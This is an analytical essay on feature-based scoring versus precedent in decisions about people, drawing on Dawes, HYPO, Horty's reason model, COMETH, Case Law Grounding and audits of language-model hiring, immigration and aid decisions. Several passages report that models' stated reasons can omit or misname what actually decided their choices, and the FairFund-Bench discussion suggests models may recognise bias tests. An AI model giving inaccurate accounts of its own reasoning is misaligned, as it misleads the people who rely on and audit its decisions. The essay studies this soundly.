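Dawes thinks linear models are useful even when nobody can measure the outcome, provided that people agree on which features are relevant and whether each counts for or against. The main example is a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one and civil-liberties groups objected. The policymakers told two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, that a bullet should stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders. The researchers had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each aim, and weighted the aims equally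 because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. They found a bullet that had more stopping power and was less likely to cause injury than the existing one, and all sides accepted it.

The result is impressive, but Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were real contenders, because every other bullet was inferior to some alternative. Any set of weights would have picked one of the eight. Listing the aims was a good way to rule out the inferior bullets, but choosing among the eight required a judgement about how much a police officer's safety matters compared with an injury to someone else. Giving the two equal weight is one such judgement.

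Dawes also says that linear models work well when a higher value of a feature points toward the same outcome whatever the other features are. This condition bears on the holism of reasons. Test scores usually meet it, but turning down a shelter place does not, as the case of the applicant with the violent former partner shows.

### Fairness to the other applicants

The moral case for stated features depends heavily on how a decision affects people other than the one being considered. Dawes points out that when a graduate school admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Dawes concludes that even making exceptions requires extreme care. This is a serious problem for case-by-case judgement when places are scarce, since the admissions office would have to look equally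 hard at every applicant.

This view is based on the principle of treating like cases alike, which Binns (2020) traces to Aristotle in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. A scoring sheet satisfies the principle easily, because the same entries always produce the same score. But Binns notes that some critics call the principle empty because it doesn't specify which similarities matter. Two college applicants may have the same exam score, though one took the exam in a second language. Whether they are alike depends on what the college thinks the score is for. A college that uses a points system still has to decide this itself, but it must do so before it sees the names and then apply the same decision to everyone.

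A stated list also gives a rejected applicant something to dispute. If the letter shows 3 points off for missed appointments, the applicant can send in discharge papers showing they were in the hospital, or argue that the deduction is too harsh. An auditor can recalculate every score and check whether some groups do worse than others. A caseworker's overall impression is hard to dispute or audit, and a language model's written reasons may omit the feature that changed its decision. A list that is open to inspection can still be unfair, as Los Angeles found with its housing scores.

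Institutions sometimes adopt this view under pressure. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a point system to divide fellowship cuts among departments. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

### Whether individual judgement generalizes too

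A person rejected by a formula may still complain of being treated as a statistic. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who defends decision by generalization, answers that supposedly individual judgements also generalize. A caseworker who excuses missed appointments because someone was in hospital relies on a belief about what people in hospital can do. An interviewer who warms to a candidate relies on a belief about how people with that manner tend to turn out. Grove and Meehl make a similar point about a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die from it. They argue that a doctor who called the percentages irrelevant because the patient was unique would be evading a reasonable question.

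Binns describes the opposing ideal of individualized justice, which holds that people should be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances rather than by rules drawn from earlier cases. This ideal draws on Aristotle, who thought that general statements about some subjects, including human behaviour, can't always be right. By this standard, even a model that treats everyone with the same features identically is unjust, because it equates people with their features and decides about them on the basis of others who had the same ones. A proper assessment would have to consider information and reasoning specific to the case. Binns accepts that this is deeply impractical for automating decisions, because the range of inputs can't be fixed in advance.

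Schauer seems right that nobody can judge a person without generalizing. But a caseworker can choose which generalization to use after reading the file, whereas the designer of a scoring sheet has to choose beforehand. Individualized justice requires the caseworker's freedom to choose. Whether people use that freedom well is partly an empirical question. The evidence suggests that they usually don't gain much from it when making predictions, but comparisons between experts and formulas can't show whether they use it well when deciding what someone deserves.

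### COMETH: learning which circumstances matter

A designer might avoid some of this rigidity by learning the features and weights from people's reactions to cases. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues do this with a system called COMETH in *Morality is Contextual* (2025). They used GPT-4 to help write 300 one-sentence scenarios, fifty for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants, mostly French or Spanish, judged fifty scenarios by choosing blame, neutral or support, so each scenario received about seventeen judgements on average.

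COMETH first uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its basic act, so that it compares thefts with thefts. It then groups scenarios about the same act if people reacted to them in similar proportions. For example, 18% of participants blamed a farmer who shot a stranger approaching the barn late at night, 24% were neutral and 59% were supportive. COMETH compares these proportions, R, with the average proportions in each existing group, C:

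D = Σ R(r) × log(R(r) / C(r))

The sum runs over the three possible responses, r, and D is zero when the proportions are identical. The scenario joins the group with the smallest D if that D is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new group. The farmer's group averages 8% blame, 33% neutral and 59% support, so D is about 0.06.

A language model then proposes five descriptive features for each group, such as "late at night", and marks which scenarios have them. COMETH learns how much each feature helps to place a scenario in the right group, and predicts that people will give the group's most common response. It can do this for a new scenario from the features alone, without human judgements of that scenario.

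Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority's judgement about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when they asked the same language models for a verdict directly. This overstates the benefit. One of the three models, Llama 8B, often failed to give an answer in the required form, with failure rates between 20% and 55% depending on the prompt. Qwen 80B always answered properly, and its average rose from 45% to 59%. The improvement was also very uneven, as these averages across prompts show:

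| Act | Qwen 80B asked directly | Qwen 80B within COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |

COMETH did better on three acts and worse on the other three. It also had the advantage of having learned from the participants' answers to other scenarios, while Qwen was prompted only for its own moral verdict. Qwen may have disagreed with these participants about euthanasia. A useful further test would show the model some of the participants' answers before asking it to predict the rest.

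Without the learned weights, average agreement fell to between 17% and 40%. This differs from Dawes's result with equal weights, probably because people know which way a good exam score should count, but not which way "late at night" should.

The features were less reliable. COMETH recorded an "armed attacker" in the farmer's case, although the scenario never mentions a weapon. For a father who steals food for his starving children, it recorded a disaster, a warehouse, a fruit stall and a cafeteria, none of which appears in the scenario. Morlat and colleagues consider such entries consistent with what a person would have put, which is hard to accept. Because the features are stated, anyone who reads the list can spot the invented weapon and object to it, but the formula will treat the stranger as armed until someone does.

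COMETH is less rigid than a scoring sheet in some ways. It can learn that urgent need excuses a theft without assuming that it excuses a lie, and nobody has to set the weights by hand. But it still decides from a closed list of features, and a good list can be hard to write. With features the researchers had assigned by hand while creating the scenarios, COMETH matched the majority on 94% of the illegal protests but only 20% of the self-interested lies. A housing office using such a system would still overlook the appointment letters sent to an old address, unless an earlier case had produced a feature for misdirected mail.

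## The view that decided cases and features should be combined

An office can list the features that matter without fixing their weights in advance, then settle which features outweigh others as it decides cases. Common-law courts work roughly this way. A judge describes an earlier case by the facts that counted for each side, and treats the outcome as a ruling on how those facts compare.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, where a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, where it follows one because they are similar. No two applicants for a housing grant are identical, so the office needs a way to tell which facts matter, whether it argues from precedent or from analogy.

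### Precedents described by factors

Surface resemblance is a poor guide to which cases are alike. In one line of cases well known to lawyers, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as alike because each was dangerous without looking it. In the 1980s the computer scientists Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that compared cases by legally relevant aspects like this one. It dealt with trade secret disputes, in which one company accuses another of stealing its confidential information. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) explains that a decision picks out the facts that mattered and ranks those in favour of the outcome above those against it.

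HYPO describes cases by dimensions. Each dimension has a test for whether it applies and a scale on which a case gets stronger or weaker for one side. One dimension is how many outsiders the company itself told the secret. The more outsiders it told, the weaker its complaint.

Ashley and Rissland demonstrate HYPO on a real dispute. Crown Industries, which made power packs for automatic doors, accused Kawneer of copying its design, but Crown had disclosed the design to a handful of outsiders. HYPO first generates an argument for Kawneer, citing *Midland-Ross*, in which a company that had disclosed its secret lost. It then generates a response for Crown, noting that the company in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders and citing *Data General*, in which a company won after telling 6,000. Its rebuttal for Kawneer is that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, while Crown's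 had not. HYPO also identifies changes to the facts that would strengthen one side. If Crown's outsiders had promised confidentiality, *Data General* would become the closest precedent and Crown would have the better argument. The court that decided the real dispute also relied on *Midland-Ross*.

The program produces arguments for both sides but no verdict, because Ashley and Rissland thought such disputes seldom have one right answer. That is reasonable for a program that assists lawyers, but an office with one grant left has to decide who gets it. Later systems simplified dimensions into factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. This let researchers define exactly when a precedent settles a new case.

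### A ranking of reasons

In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) proposes the reason model to explain how earlier decisions constrain later courts while leaving them some freedom. In this model, a court that decides a case ranks the reason for its decision above the opposing factors that were present, and later courts must not contradict that ranking.

Suppose the housing office once considered an applicant with a child, a recent hospital stay and missed appointments. It made the grant and gave the hospital stay as its reason. Let R be that reason and A the set of factors against the grant, which here contains only the missed appointments. The decision then yields this ranking:

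W < V whenever W ⊆ A and R ⊆ V

W is any set of factors against a grant, V is any set in favour of one, and ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, the hospital stay outranks the missed appointments, with or without other factors in the applicant's favour.

A new applicant also has a hospital stay and missed appointments, but no child. The only possible reason for refusing is the missed appointments. A refusal would rank the missed appointments above the hospital stay, which reverses the earlier ranking. The office therefore has to make the grant.

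Suppose the office has also proved that this applicant made a false statement about income. No earlier decision has compared a false statement with a hospital stay, so the office may refuse if the false statement is part of its reason. It may also make the grant, which would rank the hospital stay above both opposing factors. Either decision becomes a precedent for later applicants who make false statements.

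*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two other models of precedent. Under the a fortiori model, a precedent binds only if the new case has every factor that supported the earlier outcome and no additional factor against that outcome. Under the strict model, a precedent binds whenever its reason applies. The table shows what each model requires after the first grant.

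| New applicant | A fortiori model | Reason model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, hospital stay, missed appointments | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Hospital stay, missed appointments | Open | Grant | Grant |
| Hospital stay, missed appointments, false statement | Open | Open | Grant |
| Child, missed appointments | Open | Open | Open |

The strict model seems too rigid, since it makes the office ignore a proven lie. The a fortiori model lets the office refuse someone for having no child, even though having a child was not part of the reason for the earlier decision. The reason model avoids both results, but it relies on the office's account of its reasons. That is a serious weakness if a language model makes the decisions, because its stated reasons can omit the feature that determined the outcome. The a fortiori model needs only the factors and the outcome, so it may suit language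 models better despite being looser.

Ranking reasons is close to the common-law casuistry that Paulo recommends, in which a later casuist may narrow a rule but must still be able to justify the original decision. A later paper by Horty, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, proves that two such accounts of precedent are equivalent. It argues that courts build a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, in response to particular circumstances.

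Such a ranking is less informative than a set of weights. The first grant shows that a hospital stay outweighs missed appointments, but not by how much. That is enough to show that the office's original scoring sheet, which gives missed appointments more weight than a hospital stay, conflicts with the office's decision.

The model also fixes which side each factor favours. This is a problem in the case of the applicant who turned down a shelter place because a violent former partner was living there. The office can add the former partner's presence as a factor in the applicant's favour and rank it above the refusal. The verdict is then right, but the refusal still counts against the applicant.

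Precedents can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one company wins a trade secrets case and another loses despite having more factors in its favour and fewer against it. The a fortiori model may then require opposite outcomes in the same third case. The files of a busy housing office probably contain many such pairs, and a language model whose rankings change from run to run would add more. Finding these pairs would at least help the office identify which decisions to review.

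### Building a collection of judged cases

Most organisations don't have a body of precedents with factors attached. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to create one for AI systems. Its cases are questions people might ask a chatbot, and the judgement is about what kind of answer would be appropriate.

They tried the early steps on legal advice, starting with 33 seed cases, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts looked at such questions alongside five styles of answer, ranging from a refusal to specific advice with facts, and explained which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operates, what data it collects and whether any players are children.

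GPT-4 then rewrote each seed case to vary one of these dimensions. In one version the game's advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. Finally, members of the public rate each style of answer from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is and how likely it is to cause harm. They can also edit the cases, since a case that leaves out a crucial detail makes a poor precedent.

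A housing office could do the same with its old files, asking caseworkers for the dimensions and local people for the verdicts. But each request to GPT-4 changes only one dimension, which shows how much that dimension matters in one setting. To discover that a hospital stay cancels the effect of missed appointments, the office would have to vary both, as in the two-by-two test.

Feng and colleagues describe a process but don't measure whether it improves a model's answers. One attraction is that the collection stays outside the model, so an organisation can keep it when changing models.

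### Precedents compared with written rules

Two members of the same team, Chen and Zhang (2023), did measure the effect of precedents. *Case Law Grounding* compares decisions guided by past cases with decisions guided by a "constitution", a written set of rules. One task was to decide whether moderators in each of three Reddit communities had kept or removed a comment. The other was to predict how toxic a post would seem, on a scale from 1 to 5, to each of two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse.

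The method first uses software to retrieve the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one. The software compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. This step needs no list of dimensions. The model then compares each retrieved case with the new one and classifies it as a proper precedent or not. Finally, the software adopts the most common decision among the selected precedents and breaks ties in favour of the case with the most similar text.

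The language model therefore never produces a verdict itself. When the decision is whether to keep or remove a comment, the method is the exemplar formula with every similarity set to 1 or 0. A language model sets these values after reading the two texts being compared, whereas the standard exemplar model counts shared features.

Chen and Zhang ran the comparison with human participants and gpt-4-turbo-preview. The table shows the increase in accuracy compared with written rules, in percentage points.

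| Group | People deciding | Model deciding |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Often saw toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Often saw toxic posts, also a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Precedents clearly helped in four of the five groups. The differences for r/AmItheAsshole, where people discuss personal conflicts, could easily have arisen by chance. When Chen and Zhang gave the model more cases and added a sixth group, precedents did better in all six, although the gain for r/Coronavirus fell to 9.2 points.

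These gains are large, but the comparison favours precedents because accuracy here means matching what the moderators or raters decided. The same people decided the precedents, which therefore reflect habits that the written rules never mention. Chen and Zhang also acknowledge that guidelines sometimes express what a community aspires to. A housing office that tested its model this way would learn whether the model could reproduce past decisions, which is useful, but not whether those decisions were good.

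The quality of the rules also matters. The largest gain was for r/Games, which has 27 detailed rules, while the other two communities have about ten each. The model applied the r/Games rules much less accurately than people did. Some of the 32.9 points may therefore reflect an older model's difficulty with a long rulebook.

### Binding precedents and the number retrieved

Chen and Zhang also tested whether precedents should be binding. They could test this only with people, because the full set of precedents did not fit in the model's prompt. After choosing precedents, each participant made a final decision and was free to depart from them. In the four groups where binding precedents had clearly beaten written rules, these free decisions did not clearly beat the rules. Participants seem to have been better at recognising relevant cases than at drawing conclusions from them, much as Dawes's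 judges knew which features mattered but combined them badly.

The opposite happened in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions informed by past cases beat the written rules by 20 points and binding precedents gave no clear benefit. Chen and Zhang suggest that comments in that community are often long and full of context, so a past case can be relevant and still have the wrong outcome because of some other detail. A caseworker's files probably resemble these comments more than they resemble posts about video games. This is a reason to hesitate before binding a housing office to its nearest precedents, but not a strong one, since people judged only about thirty comments from r/AmItheAsshole and about ten from r/Coronavirus.

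The number of retrieved cases had no consistent effect. Chen and Zhang estimated the results for 1, 3, 5 and 10 cases by discarding the more distant ones from the 15 retrieved. In some groups accuracy levelled off at three or five cases, while in r/Games it was still rising at ten. Accuracy was erratic with very few cases. Sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right outcome, so any choice among them would have been wrong. An office could find a suitable number only by testing on cases whose right answer it already knew.

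### Precedents in professional ethics

More recent work has moved to engineering ethics, a field with established precedent. The US National Society of Professional Engineers has a code of ethics and a review board that publishes decisions on particular cases. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) introduced ProEthica, a system that uses a language model to compare new problems with these decisions.

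In *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026), the model extracts nine kinds of component from the text of a case: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. An ontology, a formal set of definitions, restricts what may go under each heading. For example, if an engineer learns that a client has hidden a structural fault, the engineer's job would be a role, the duty to protect the public an obligation, and a confidentiality agreement perhaps a constraint. ProEthica then searches for precedents with similar text and components that match under the ontology.

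Rauch's system is the most thorough combination of the two approaches so far, because it uses a written code, extracted features and whole cases. Rauch intends it to assist professionals and leave the judgement to them. The evidence for it is thin. Rauch reports that in early tests it found relevant precedents and matched professional standards better than a language model alone, but gives no figures.

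### Using cases to give principles a meaning

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues more broadly for basing AI alignment on cases. Alignment means trying to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and one way to do this is to train a model on written principles. Caputo objects that a principle such as "be fair" leaves the model to apply whatever sense of "fair" it absorbed from its training text, so nobody can be sure how it will treat an unfamiliar case. A set of decisions that people have accepted as fair makes the meaning of the word more definite, as court decisions do for a vague statute.

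Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observes that people often agree about a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on anything deeper. Sunstein calls these incompletely theorized agreements. One caseworker may excuse a hospital patient's missed appointments out of concern for the neediest. Another may do so because people shouldn't suffer for what they can't control. Like Jonsen and Toulmin's commissioners, they can accept the same precedent without settling that difference.

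The claim that cases make a model more predictable needs testing. When Caputo wrote the essay in 2024, nobody had used the Case Repositories method to train a model, and the essay calls for experiments. Chen and Zhang's results offer some support, but they come from giving the model cases while it decides, not from training it on them.

Caputo also discusses the old objection that any two cases are alike in endless ways. Sunstein accepts that reasoning by analogy can't supply its own test of relevance, but replies that general principles constrain a judge even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld forced sterilisation by appeal to the public welfare, without checking that idea against narrower principles that might have explained the earlier cases better. The criticism is fair, but Holmes also used analogies in that opinion and still upheld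 the sterilisation. Sunstein later conceded that choosing between analogies requires some theory.

### Whether the list of features comes back

A system that finds precedents by listed dimensions has to extract features before it can compare cases. A critic could say that this is just feature-based scoring with a store of past cases added. The objection is right about HYPO, whose designers wrote thirteen dimensions by hand. A fact that fitted none of them could not affect which precedents the program found. ProEthica's headings are much broader, and almost anything could count as a state or an event. But a language model fills them in and may add details that are not in the case. COMETH's list of features, also written by a language model, included a weapon for a story that did not mention one.

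Case Law Grounding compares whole texts, so it doesn't need a list of features, but nobody has stated what makes two texts similar. An embedding might well match a case about an exploding bottle with other cases about bottles and miss the case about the coffee urn. Chen and Zhang found a related problem with long cases, which offer more chances for irrelevant similarities. For decisions about people, a sensible compromise would be to search by both text and listed features, then have the decision-maker read the retrieved files in full. The features would help find precedents without limiting what the decision-maker could notice in them.

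Another reply, based on the reason model, is that the list can grow with each decision. A caseworker who finds that an applicant's appointment letters went to an old address can name this as a new factor, rank it above the missed appointments and make the grant the same day, without waiting for a new scoring sheet. Later applicants whose letters go astray can cite the decision.

The reply works only if somebody notices the letters. It also doesn't settle how to describe the facts, for instance when the hospital stay began only after the last missed appointment. If the file lists only "hospital stay" and "missed appointments", the precedent requires a grant. If the office describes the earlier factor as "a hospital stay that explains the absences", the precedent doesn't apply. The logic applies only after someone has chosen a description, so it can't determine which one is right. Combining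 cases and features therefore still depends on a careful reader, though the reader's choices are at least on record for others to challenge.

### Who chooses the precedents

Case Law Grounding uses past decisions by moderators or raters as precedents. This takes little effort, but it preserves their mistakes. If a housing office had favoured white applicants for years, a model bound by its past decisions would tend to continue doing so, and could cite a precedent each time. Chen and Zhang suggest letting decision-makers flag precedents they disagree with, retiring old precedents that are rarely cited, and reviewing later decisions that relied on an overturned case. They also warn that their results may not carry over to more marginalised groups.

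In Case Repositories, the public has a say only after experts have chosen the dimensions. Caputo, who has since begun working with that team, thinks this narrows the range of views too early. Caputo proposes that members of the public choose principles, a language model generate many applications of them, and people judge the results. When people who hold different principles reach the same verdict on a case, that case would become a fixed point for later decisions. The public would also discuss which similarities should count, much as a legislature can correct a line of court decisions.

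This would be more democratic, but it would give the language model a lot of influence over which issues are considered, because people can judge only the cases they are shown. If the model varied applicants' ages and incomes but never whether their letters had arrived, the public would have no chance to judge whether lost letters should matter. Experts from housing offices might have raised the issue at once, so it would be better to let both the public and experts propose variations.

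The order of decisions also matters because, under the reason model, the first caseworker to meet a conflict between two factors settles it for everyone else. If that caseworker had refused the applicant with the hospital stay because of the missed appointments, the opposite ranking would now bind the office and be just as consistent. Courts deal with this through appeals and the power to overrule, and a housing office would need something similar. It would also have to decide how much of one applicant's file another may see. A refused applicant can't contest a precedent without knowing its facts, but those facts may include another person's illness or violent partner. Some of Chen and Zhang's participants were uneasy about reading the full text of other people's posts, even after the researchers had removed identifying details.

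## Whether model decisions behave like a weighted sum of attributes

The arguments for features, cases and precedents are about how people ought to decide. Researchers have also started to measure how language models' decisions about people depend on the facts. In several experiments, a weighted sum of listed attributes predicted the decisions well. These results are good evidence of how a model treats short, tidy profiles, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a full account of someone's circumstances.

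### How the experiments work

The usual method comes from research on human judgement. An experimenter chooses some attributes, such as education and years of experience, and gives each a few possible values. The experimenter then combines the values at random, or in every possible way, to create many invented people. The model rates each person or chooses between two of them. Because each attribute varies independently, the experimenter can measure its effect separately. This is harder with real records, where attributes are often correlated. For example, older applicants usually have more experience.

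Next, the experimenter fits an additive formula to the decisions to infer the weight of each attribute. The housing office's scoring sheet works the other way, starting with set weights and using them to reach decisions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) fits such formulas to compare how language models and organisations weigh the same facts.

To look for interactions, the experimenter fits a second formula that includes them and compares it with the first, as *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) describes. Ideally, the experimenter then tests both formulas on new decisions, because extra terms almost always improve the fit to the old ones.

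### Scoring freelancers

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. They combined the attributes of French software developers in every possible way to make 10,800 profiles, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. The model scored each of the 172,800 pairs out of 10 for the probability of hiring. Only 2.48% of pairs got different scores on repeated runs, which made it far more consistent than the models that ranked households for shelter.

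The table shows how much some attributes lowered the score, compared with a candidate who matched the project in every way.

| Difference from the ideal candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No history on the hiring platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work, but the project is on-site | −0.5 |
| Closely related technical skills | −0.3 |
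| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

Adding up such effects explained 90% of the variance in the scores. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can detect interactions that aren't specified in advance, and it explained 93%. They conclude that the language model behaves in this setting as if it applied a weighted sum, but they don't claim that it computes one. The additive formula explained 86.5% of the variance for a second occupation, writing web content.

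The forest's figure comes from the same data that trained it, which tends to overstate a flexible method's accuracy. But a forest of shallow trees can miss interactions, so the gap of three percentage points isn't a firm upper limit on their effect. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so a formula that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained typically misses by about 0.4 points. That error is larger than the penalty for closely related skills, though rounding in the model's scores may account for some of it.

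The additive formula is also more complicated than it looks. A preference for remote work lowers a candidate's score by half a point only if the project is on-site. This is an interaction between two facts, which the researchers combined into a single attribute, a mismatch, before adding up the scores. They also gave each daily rate its own weight, which mattered because rates that were too low counted against candidates, as did rates that were too high. One of the model's explanations was that a low rate might indicate limited experience. A formula that subtracted a fixed amount for every extra euro would have fitted worse.

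Hoffmann and colleagues found small interactions with names and degrees. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for a man with an Arabic-sounding name than for a man with a European name, a difference of about 3%. Changing the task had a larger effect. When the model ranked three candidates instead of scoring one, skills became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation counted for less, and names and degrees counted for more. The weights therefore describe how the model does a particular task, so an office that changes the task would have to measure them again.

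### How a good fit can hide an interaction

A figure of 90% leaves quite a lot of room for reading facts in context. Suppose a caseworker adds 2 points for a child, 3 for an eviction notice and 1 for a hospital stay, and subtracts 3 for missed appointments, but ignores missed appointments when the applicant was in hospital. Suppose also that all sixteen combinations of these facts are equally common.

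The best additive formula for this caseworker subtracts 1.5 points for missed appointments. That is wrong for everyone who missed any, since the caseworker subtracts 3 points from some of them and nothing from the rest. The formula nevertheless explains most of the variance, which has five parts:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Child | 1.00 |
| Eviction notice | 2.25 |
| Missed appointments, on average | 0.56 |
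| Hospital stay, on average | 1.56 |
| Interaction | 0.56 |

The total is 5.94, and the additive formula captures all of it except the 0.56 that comes from the interaction. The formula therefore explains 1 − 0.56/5.94, or about 91%. If only one applicant in ten had been in hospital, the figure would rise above 96% because there would be fewer exceptions to get wrong, even though the caseworker would be treating each applicant in the same way as before.

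A high overall fit is therefore possible even if the decision-maker's interpretation of some facts depends entirely on others. Estimating the interaction directly, or examining the applicants for whom the two formulas give different results, is more informative.

### Choosing immigrants

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, repeated an earlier experiment on American attitudes to immigration, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the participants. They generated 10,000 pairs of applicants, described by nine attributes such as education, profession, reason for applying and previous trips to the United States. The model had to imagine being an immigration officer and choose one applicant from each pair. The fitted formula gives each applicant a total, U, and converts the difference between the totals into a probability:

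P(first applicant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U₁ − U₂))

Suppose two applicants differ only in that the first has a contract with an American employer and the second will look for work on arrival. The fitted weights imply that GPT-4 would choose the first about 99% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 91% and people about 65%. Both models were much more predictable than people, at least on this attribute.

Mao and Zhao left interactions out of the analysis to keep their results comparable with the original experiment, but some appeared in the models' answers when they were interviewed. According to GPT-4's answer, education might count for less than language or experience if the applicant's career did not require a degree. GPT-3.5's answer compared two applicants who both said they were escaping persecution, and cast doubt on the one who had often visited the country as a tourist, since that person could have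 asked for asylum earlier. A good caseworker might also read the visits this way, though they would raise no such doubt about someone who wanted to join family.

The remark doesn't show that the interaction affected any choices, and the interviews and choices clearly differed on another point. GPT-4 said that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, but when choosing, it somewhat preferred Iraqi and Sudanese applicants to otherwise similar Indian ones. The data to test the asylum remark already exist. Mao and Zhao warn that adding interactions could overfit the data, which is a fair worry about adding all of them at once. But this interaction would add only eight terms to a formula fitted to 10,000 choices, because the reason for applying has three possible values and the number of previous trips has five.

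Some experiments that test for interactions find them. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) fitted an additive formula and one with interactions to the judgements of language models playing jurors, before and after a statement by the defendant. Judgements were generally milder after the statement when juror and defendant had similar backgrounds. But emotion alone or remorse alone softened the judgement less as the match got closer. The additive formula was still useful for showing which cue each model responded to most.

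### Dividing money between people in need

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models short first-person appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. These appeals resemble a housing file more than a list of attributes does. In one, someone without a working car has lost most of their shifts and is two months behind on rent. The versions differ only in why the car isn't working. It was damaged in an accident, or it broke down after the owner put off getting the engine checked, or the owner crashed it while driving drunk. Another version of the drunk-driving story adds that the person takes responsibility and has started counselling.

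Lukk had the models rate single appeals from 1 to 5, rank several appeals together, and divide $10,000 among several applicants. When dividing the money, the models gave an average of $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside, or structural, cause than to people who had caused it themselves. Among people with a stigmatised cause such as drunk driving, those who had taken a step towards recovery received $795 more. These effects were consistent across tasks and models.

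The effects of names were much smaller and changed with the task. Models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than White applicants, but ranked Asian applicants slightly lower. When the appeals in a group were identical except for names suggesting different races, nearly all the models divided the money equally. When the appeals also described different situations, the average gap between White applicants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise the identical appeals as a test for bias, although identical appeals should receive equal amounts anyway.

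Lukk also varied the instructions for a subset of the appeals. The original wording covered only funding priority. One variant added "who would benefit most from receiving the funds", which Lukk describes as need, and another added "who is most deserving of support", which Lukk describes as merit. The figures are medians across the models.

| Criterion in the instructions | Structural cause over self-inflicted cause | Recovery over no recovery |
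|---|---|---|
| Funding priority only | $165 | $100 |
| Need | $280 | $433 |
| Merit | $381 | $467 |

A question about merit would understandably increase the penalty for causing one's own hardship. The effect of the need wording is more surprising, because someone who neglected an engine would seem to benefit from rent money as much as someone whose car was damaged in an accident. Perhaps the models treat carelessness as a sign that the money will do less good, or perhaps naming any criterion makes them divide the money less evenly. Six extra words about merit more than doubled the gap, so an office could not rely on a single estimate of the weight a model gives to self-inflicted hardship.

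Details of the experiment unrelated to the applicants can matter even more. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a follow-up to *FairFund-Bench*, five models rated profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. A candidate's position in the list had the largest effect.

### What a model says decided its choice

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the attribute a model names as decisive with the one its behaviour implies. The models chose between drugs, policies or software, not people, so the results are only indirect evidence about decisions such as housing grants. In a typical question, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with each drug better than the other on at least one attribute. The model then named the attribute that mattered most.

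Freedman and Toni fitted an additive formula to each model's choices on 400 problems and used it to predict choices on 100 new ones. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.6, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy contributes 0.9 in favour of A, and safety contributes 1.2. If the formula predicts that the model will choose A, safety counts as the deciding attribute, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

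Across four small models, each tested with more and with less reasoning, the formula predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% when every attribute had equal weight. But the attribute the model named matched the formula's deciding attribute only 61.0% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

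Some of the mismatch has explanations other than a lack of insight. In the example, a model that named efficacy because it usually matters most would count as wrong. Disagreement was also more common when the two largest contributions were close, at 42.0% in the closest quarter of cases and 11.0% in the quarter with the widest gap. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) makes a similar point about people, whose reported weights can differ from their fitted ones because they lack insight, judge inconsistently, or had different attributes in mind from the ones the researcher measured.

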